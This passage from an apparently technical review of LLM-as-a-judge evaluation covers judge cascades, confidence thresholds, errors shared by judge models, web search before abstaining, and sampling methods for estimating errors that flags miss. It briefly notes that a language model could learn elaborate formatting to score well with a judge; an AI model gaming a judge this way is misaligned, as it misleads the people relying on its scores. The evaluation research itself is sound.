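| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | $5.04 | 3.14 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

Jev keeps up with GPT-6 when the verdict can be read directly from the text, such as whether a reply is polite or whether the supplied evidence supports a claim. It falls behind when the verdict requires reasoning. On logic puzzles, Jev was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-6 95.9%. Faulty labels don't explain the gap on JudgeBench. A person who checked 69 disputed items without knowing which judge gave which verdict agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

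In the cascade, Jev judges each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it to 1,610 others:

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,340 | 270 | 1,610 |
| Escalated to GPT-6 | 24.8% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Share of Jev's errors escalated | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy of Jev alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
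| Accuracy of the cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy of GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Fee compared with GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% | 41% |

The cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-6, its second stage, at 41% of the price. This was possible because Jev was sometimes right, with high confidence, on pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

Based on these figures, using Jev's confidence as a flag would send experts about 507 pairs containing about 125 of Jev's errors, a recall of 85% and a yield of about 25%. This is a strong result for a confidence flag, since the same number of random pairs would have a yield of about 9%.

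But *JEV-as-a-Judge* escalates flagged pairs to another language model, GPT-6, rather than to a person. The cascade was wrong on about 106 pairs. About 22 of these errors were confident verdicts from Jev, and the other 84 or so were GPT-6's verdicts on pairs that Jev had flagged. A human expert in GPT-6's place would have had a chance to correct those 84, though some may be faulty labels in the benchmarks.

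### Thresholds for particular tasks

In the same study, the overall average obscured a large loss on JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the rule for choosing a threshold picked 0.7, which was meant to keep the cascade within two percentage points of GPT-5.6's accuracy. On the held-out pairs, the cascade gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. The overall loss was only about 0.1 points because RewardBench supplied most of the pairs.

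The problem was partly that the rule used the measured loss without allowing for chance. In simulations with GPT-6 as the second judge, it lost more than two points in 40–50% of random draws, however many labels it had. A stricter rule requires a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, much as Jung and colleagues do with their upper bound. With about 100 labels, it cut the share of draws that lost more than two points to about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut that share to below 1%.

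The stricter rule was then tested on two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers, where Jev alone was right only 76.1% of the time. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both sets. But because Jev was wrong so often, the cascade escalated 74% of the 570 pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Flagging the same pairs for experts would have caught 93% of Jev's errors, but Jev was wrong on only about 30% of the flagged pairs, compared with 24% of pairs chosen at random.

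### Confidence when the wrong answer is better styled

A threshold set on ordinary pairs can let through many more errors if style misleads the judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this with RM-Bench, which has each right and wrong answer in three styles, from plain to elaborate. The researchers could therefore vary the style while the content stayed the same:

| Which answer is more elaborate | AUROC of Jev's confidence |
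|---|---|
| The right one | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.84 |
| The wrong one | 0.76 |

When the wrong answer was more elaborate, 57 (7.9%) of the 720 verdicts Jev gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. When the right answer was more elaborate, the error rate at that confidence was 1.5%. A team that calibrated only on pairs where the right answer was more elaborate would badly underestimate the rate of confident errors on pairs where the wrong answer was.

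GPT-6 was much harder to mislead than Jev. Its accuracy fell from 91.8% when the styles matched to 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, while Jev's fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. Escalation therefore corrected most of Jev's mistakes on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade scored 89.1% on these pairs, one point below GPT-6. A threshold of 0.99 matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 76% of the pairs.

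This matters for training because reward models overrate elaborate formatting, among other features. If a language model learns to write elaborate answers to score well with a judge, the judge's confidence will probably become a poorer guide to the judge's own errors. On the free-text responses that judges had to check without a source, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so no confidence threshold would help separate its correct verdicts from its errors.

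### Errors that the stronger model repeats

Escalation to another model can correct an error only if that model gets the item right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong and repeated the error on the other 15. If their errors were independent, GPT-6 would have repeated only about five. Those 15 errors would remain at any escalation threshold, even one that escalated every pair.

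When Jev was most confident, GPT-6 made almost all the same errors. Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items and was right on 97.8% of them, which leaves about 50 errors. GPT-6 was right or wrong together with Jev on all but two of these items, so asking it for a second opinion would have flagged at most two of the errors. Some of the 50 are probably not errors. When a person checked 26 factual answers that both judges had apparently got wrong, the evidence contradicted or failed to support the benchmark's label for 24.

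*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar overlap in ratings of essays, dialogue and other text. The study examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with ordered levels, such as scores from 1 to 5. Three cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 94.8%. Many of these ratings are debatable, though, because on the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

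The gain from escalation was correspondingly small. Even when the researchers chose thresholds after seeing the results, cascades that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, though they often cost less than half as much as the best language-model judge. This is less encouraging than the JudgeBench result. Unlike the JudgeBench test, the study didn't use GPT-6 as a second stage, and its ratings rarely have one objectively correct answer, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

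A first stage that works differently from the second might make different mistakes. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a language model write short programs that score answers by fixed rules. The programs settle clear cases by vote and pass the uncertain ones to a language-model judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy by 5 points over the judge alone and nearly tripled the speed. But one language model wrote all the programs, so they may agree on an error that comes from that model's criteria for a good answer.

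### Searching for evidence before giving up

A judge can also look for information that neither it nor another model has. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's token probabilities show little uncertainty, the program accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, the program abstains and marks the item for human review, which the researchers didn't carry out.

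The search made a large difference. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known subjects, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 44% of its own answers correctly from memory and 88% with search results. On answers from a larger Llama model, the same judge's accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, the target was no more than 20% wrong verdicts. The program could then accept 7% of this judge's verdicts on its own answers without searching and 82% with searching. At a stricter target of 5%, it could accept almost none on this set.

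The risk guarantee resembles the one in *Trust or Escalate*. It bounds the average error rate among accepted verdicts, whether or not the judge searched before reaching them. Confident errors count towards that average, but the guarantee sets no separate limit on them. A judge that confidently held one misconception could be wrong every time it came up, as long as it was right often enough elsewhere.

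The formal proof covers two thresholds fixed in advance, but the program tries many pairs on the calibration data and picks the one that accepts the most items. A stricter version corrects for this selection. Even without the correction, the average error rate in the experiments stayed within the target, including when the researchers repeated the web searches three months later. Badshah and colleagues say that changing the task, judge or evaluated model requires a new calibration.

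The labels are also not fully independent of the judges. Three of the four judges were Qwen models, and another Qwen model produced the labels by deciding whether each answer matched the reference answer. Seeing the reference answer makes labeling much easier than judging from memory, so any shared bias is probably small. But the choice of labels affects the result. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and a 15% target, the program accepted 56% of items on Natural Questions with the Qwen model's labels and none with labels that required an exact match of words. Exact matching counts many correct answers as wrong, which makes the judge look worse than it is.

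Web evidence could expose an error that every judge makes, because it doesn't depend on what the judges learned in training. But the program searches only when the judge is uncertain. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 14-billion-parameter judge settled about 45% of items without a search at the 20% target, so any confident errors on those items went unchecked.

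## Checking a random sample of the outputs no flag raised

When experts or web searches check only uncertain verdicts, confident errors go unchecked. A team can address this by reserving part of the experts' time for a random sample of unflagged outputs. The experts will find few errors there, but the team can use the sample to estimate how many errors the flag misses, which it can't do from the scores alone.

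### Estimating the total from two samples

Suppose a flag marks 2,000 of 10,000 outputs. Scores are wrong for 30% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the other 8,000. That makes 600 flagged errors and 160 unflagged ones, but the team doesn't know these numbers, and its experts have time for only 400 reviews.

If all 400 outputs they read are flagged, they will find about 120 errors and learn nothing about the other 160. If they instead read a random 300 of the flagged outputs and a random 100 of the unflagged ones, they will find about 90 errors among the flagged outputs and about 2 among the unflagged.

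To estimate the total, the team weights each error by the inverse of that output's chance of selection. A flagged output had a chance of 300 in 2,000, so each error there stands for 6.67 errors. An unflagged output had a chance of 100 in 8,000, so each error there stands for 80:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = 90\times\frac{2000}{300} + 2\times\frac{8000}{100} = 760$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the expert finds that output $i$ has a wrong score and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the output's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is right on average however poor the flag is, as long as every output has some chance of selection. The 300 flagged outputs that the experts read must therefore be chosen at random too. If the experts read the 300 with the most disagreement, their findings wouldn't apply to the other 1,700.

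The standard error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2000^2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{300}+\frac{8000^2\times 0.02\times 0.98}{100}} \approx 124$$

The unflagged sample accounts for more than four fifths of the variance, because each error found there adds 80 to the estimate. With 2 errors in 100 reviews, a 95% interval for the number of unflagged errors runs from about 20 to 560, so the flag's recall could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. That is imprecise, but it rules out some bad possibilities, such as 2,000 unflagged errors, which would mean a recall of only 23%.

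The best way to divide the reviews depends on what the team wants from them:

| Reviews | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 flagged | 120 | No estimate |
| 300 flagged, 100 unflagged | 92 | 124 |
| 180 flagged, 220 unflagged | 58 | 102 |
| 400 at random from the whole batch | 30 | 133 |

The split in the third row gives the most precise estimate possible with 400 reviews of these two groups, but it finds about half as many errors as reading only flagged outputs. The 300–100 split finds 28 fewer errors than reading only flagged outputs. It finds three times as many as a random sample of the whole batch, and its estimate is slightly more precise than that sample's.

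### How many reviews a rare fault takes

If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of outputs, the probability that a random sample of $n$ outputs contains no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a team needs to review 149 outputs if the fault affects 2% of them, 299 if it affects 1%, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that each comparison took an hour. At that pace, 149 reviews take about four weeks of full-time work and 3,000 take about a year and a half.

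A sample with no errors is weak evidence that the unflagged outputs have none. If their true error rate is 2%, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. The estimated number of errors in the unflagged outputs would then be zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 240 among the 8,000.

Teams can spread the review over time. A team that checks 100 unflagged outputs a week will reach 3,000 in 30 weeks, and can pool the results if the model, the scorers and the flag stay the same.

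Sampling from the outputs the scorers selected, rather than from everything the model wrote, also helps because selection makes faults that raise scores more common. If picking the best of 32 answers raises a fault's rate from 0.1% to about 3%, reviewing 94 selected answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Turning one discovery into a search

In the example, the random sample covers 1.25% of the unflagged outputs, so on average it contains 1.25% of the cases of any fault among them. That is enough to measure a common blind spot, but not to correct all the outputs it affects.

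One discovered error can lead to many others, though. Suppose that half of the 160 unflagged errors are answers that cite a source that doesn't exist. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If an expert notices the false citation, a program can look up every citation in the 8,000 outputs, and experts can read the answers whose citations have no match. This could find nearly all 80 cases, whereas finding even half of them by random review would take about 4,000 reviews. The approach works only for errors that a program can search for, which may exclude subtle mistakes in medical reasoning.

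The team has to keep the errors from such a search separate from its random sample. If it gave each of the 80 errors a weight of 80, they would count as 6,400. It is better to treat the search as a new flag and draw the next random sample from outputs that neither flag raises.

Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting each output's disagreement against its error, as measured by an independent reference, and examining the corner where disagreement is low and error is high. They also suggest splitting the plot by task, length and initial score. This could show where shared errors are concentrated, but only if the team has reviewed enough low-disagreement outputs to put points in that corner.

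### Reviewing uncertain outputs more often

A flag divides outputs into only two groups, while many scorers give each output its own level of uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed making an output's chance of review depend on the model's uncertainty and then correcting for the unequal chances. For an average label over $n$ outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

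Here $f_i$ is the model's label, $Y_i$ is the expert's label, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if an expert reviewed the output and 0 if not. The formula starts from the model's labels and corrects them using the weighted reviews.

Giving uncertain outputs a higher chance of review saves labels if uncertainty is a good guide to error, but it can make the estimate less precise if the model is confidently wrong. Each output with an error contributes to the estimate's variance in proportion to $1/\pi_i - 1$, where $\pi_i$ is the output's chance of review. With 400 random reviews of 10,000 outputs, this factor is 24 for every output. If the model's high confidence lowers an output's chance of review to 0.1%, the factor is 999. Most samples will then miss such errors, and the occasional sample that includes one will greatly overestimate the total number of errors.

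In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used three sets of texts labelled by GPT-4o to estimate how many news articles leaned right, how many headlines contained misinformation, and how hedging affected the politeness of requests. When they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human labelling, the intervals around their estimates were often wide.

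Their solution blends the uncertainty-based chances with uniform ones:

$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\,(\pi^{\text{unif}})^{\rho}$$

The blending weight $\rho$ runs from 0 for only uncertainty-based sampling to 1 for only random sampling. If a confident output has a 0.1% chance of being sampled based on uncertainty and a 4% chance under uniform sampling, then $\rho = 0.5$ raises its chance to about 0.6%, before rescaling to fit the budget. The method sets $\rho$ from an estimate of where the model makes errors, and moves towards random sampling when that estimate seems unreliable. On all three tasks, the blend was essentially never worse than either random or uncertainty-based sampling, and it sometimes beat both.

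Research on active testing, which estimates a model's average error by labelling a few well-chosen inputs, has produced conflicting results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) were more likely to select an input if a second model predicted a large error on it. On text classification, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% across their settings, compared with random sampling.

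Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted this kind of weighting to models that write out their answers, but the adapted method did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the second model is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model.

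Their alternative is closer to the two-group example. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary, with one group for questions on which all ten answers agree. Every group gets some labels, and a constant in the formula prevents the unanimous group from getting too few. With the researchers' settings, the most uncertain group can get labels at most about 1.7 times the rate of the unanimous group. This method reduced squared error by up to 28% and saved 22.9% of labels on average.

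These savings are modest, and they were measured on benchmarks whose answers a program could check. Neither active-testing paper measured how many errors a flag misses when judges grade open-ended outputs. Li and colleagues' work on texts labelled by GPT-4o is closer to this case, but it estimated totals and effects, not a flag's recall. Lail's recent trial selected judged items for expert labels, but it measured how much the labels improved predictions, not how many errors a flag missed.

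### Whether a stronger judge can do the experts' work

A team might prefer to have a stronger judge check every unflagged output. Checking 8,000 outputs would cost under $100 at the price *JEV-as-a-Judge* reported for GPT-6. Suppose the stronger judge catches 112 of the 160 unflagged errors, or 70%, and marks 3% of the correct scores as wrong, which adds 235 false alarms.

Experts who read the 347 outputs that the judge objected to would find errors in 32% of them, a slightly higher rate than in the flagged outputs. The 70% figure may be optimistic, because GPT-6 repeated nearly all of Jev's apparent errors when Jev was certain of its verdict.

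The judge's objections are a poor count of errors, because there are more than twice as many objections as errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting such counts with the judge's error rates on a set of human-labelled items. In the example, the corrected error rate is

$$\frac{347/8000-0.03}{0.70-0.03} \approx 2\%$$

which gives the right total of 160. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the judge objects to 4% of the correct scores from a new model and the team still assumes 3%, the corrected total rises to about 277. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of correction may not hold equally well for every model in a comparison.

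A safer option is to combine the judge's verdicts with new expert labels on a random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. If the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the true ones is $r$, the verdicts can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

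The limit holds for any unbiased estimate from a random sample, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, $r^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of expert labels.

This condition is hard to meet for unflagged outputs. In the example, 98% of them have correct scores, so a judge that approved every score would agree with the experts on 98% without saving any labels. To save more than half of the labels, a judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 98%. The judge in the example agrees on 96%, and its correlation with the truth is 0.46, so 79 expert labels combined with its judgments would be as informative as 100 expert labels alone.

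Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real judges. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On conversations that GPT-4 judged, it came close to two in some cases. These judges are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on a particular model. It allows for larger gains when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and more elaborate sampling might also increase the gain somewhat.

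Judges become less biased as they improve. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. But this doesn't show whether the remaining errors differ from those of the original scorers, and collecting more verdicts doesn't show it either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined 48 sets of judge comparisons and found that even 26 times as many comparisons revealed nothing about how much a feature such as length biased the judge. It proposes using a few trusted labels to test any correction for such a bias.

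### When the reference labels are noisy

Expert labels contain mistakes too, and these matter most where true errors are rare. Suppose experts give the wrong verdict on a random 5% of outputs. Among the 8,000 unflagged outputs, they would miss 8 of the 160 errors and mark 392 correct scores as wrong. The estimate would average 544 unflagged errors, more than three times the true number.

A second opinion on each objection greatly reduces this problem. The experts would object to about 7 of the 100 sampled outputs, so a second expert would need to read only those 7. If the team counted an error only when both experts found one, and their mistakes were independent, the estimate would average about 164.

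Noisy labels also distort estimates of the error that an ensemble's members share, as Afrin and Shihab show. If the reference scores an output of true quality $q$ as $q + \eta$, each member's apparent error, which is its score minus the reference's, becomes $e_j - \eta$ instead of $e_j$. The extra term is the same for all members, so it looks exactly like a shared error and leaves their disagreement unchanged. If $\eta$ is unrelated to the members' errors, its variance adds to the apparent error variance of the ensemble's average.

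Two references with independent errors solve this. The team measures the ensemble's average error once against each reference and multiplies the two results:

$$E[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The other terms average to zero because the three errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab tested this on simulated scores with a true error variance of 0.625. When each reference had a noise variance of 1, the estimated error variance was 1.626 with a single reference and 0.623 with the pair.

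Real references are harder to trust than simulated ones. On maths questions, the scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of only 0.42. The chosen answers fell short of the best available ones by an average of 3.8 points on one model's scores and 6.1 on the other's. So although the simulation confirms the algebra, it doesn't show that two language models can serve as independent references.

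Afrin and Shihab also used two references to build a certificate, meaning an upper limit on how far an ensemble overrates the answer it picks. For each of $m$ prompts, they take two answers and compare the ensemble's scores with both references. The difference between the two answers removes any constant offset for that prompt. The products of these differences give an estimate of the error variance, to which the certificate adds a margin for chance:

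$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2m}}$$

The 4 comes from the range of possible scores, and 0.025 is the accepted risk that the variance limit is too low. The test on maths questions used exact answers as one reference and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of candidates, the certificate therefore guaranteed only that the overstatement would not exceed the largest amount the scale allowed. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, far more than most teams could ask experts to grade.

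A team can still learn a lot from a few hundred expert reviews, because estimating how often unflagged outputs are wrong takes far fewer labels than guaranteeing a limit on the error of the highest-scoring answer.

### Mistakes that experts share

A second expert helps only if the two experts make different mistakes. Human raters, for example, shared the reward models' preference for lists. If reviewers are likewise impressed by citations and don't look them up, they will find no invented sources in the random sample, whether it contains 100 outputs or 3,000.

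If the experts share a mistake that the scorers don't make, the ensemble will appear to have a shared error that it doesn't have. This happens, for example, when two experts both wrongly reject a correct new treatment. The two-reference method can't correct for this, because the experts' errors aren't independent.

Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to people as well as language models. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are evaluating, their votes can at best halve the number of more reliable labels a team needs.

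Experts with different training may help, but Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they came from two universities. An exact test or a search for the cited source is more likely to catch shared errors, because it doesn't rely on the reviewer's impression of the answer.

A team can also check its experts by planting outputs with known errors among those they review. If the experts approve 6 of 20 planted answers that cite invented sources, they probably miss a substantial share of the real cases too, and the team can have someone look up every citation. But the team can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already recognised.
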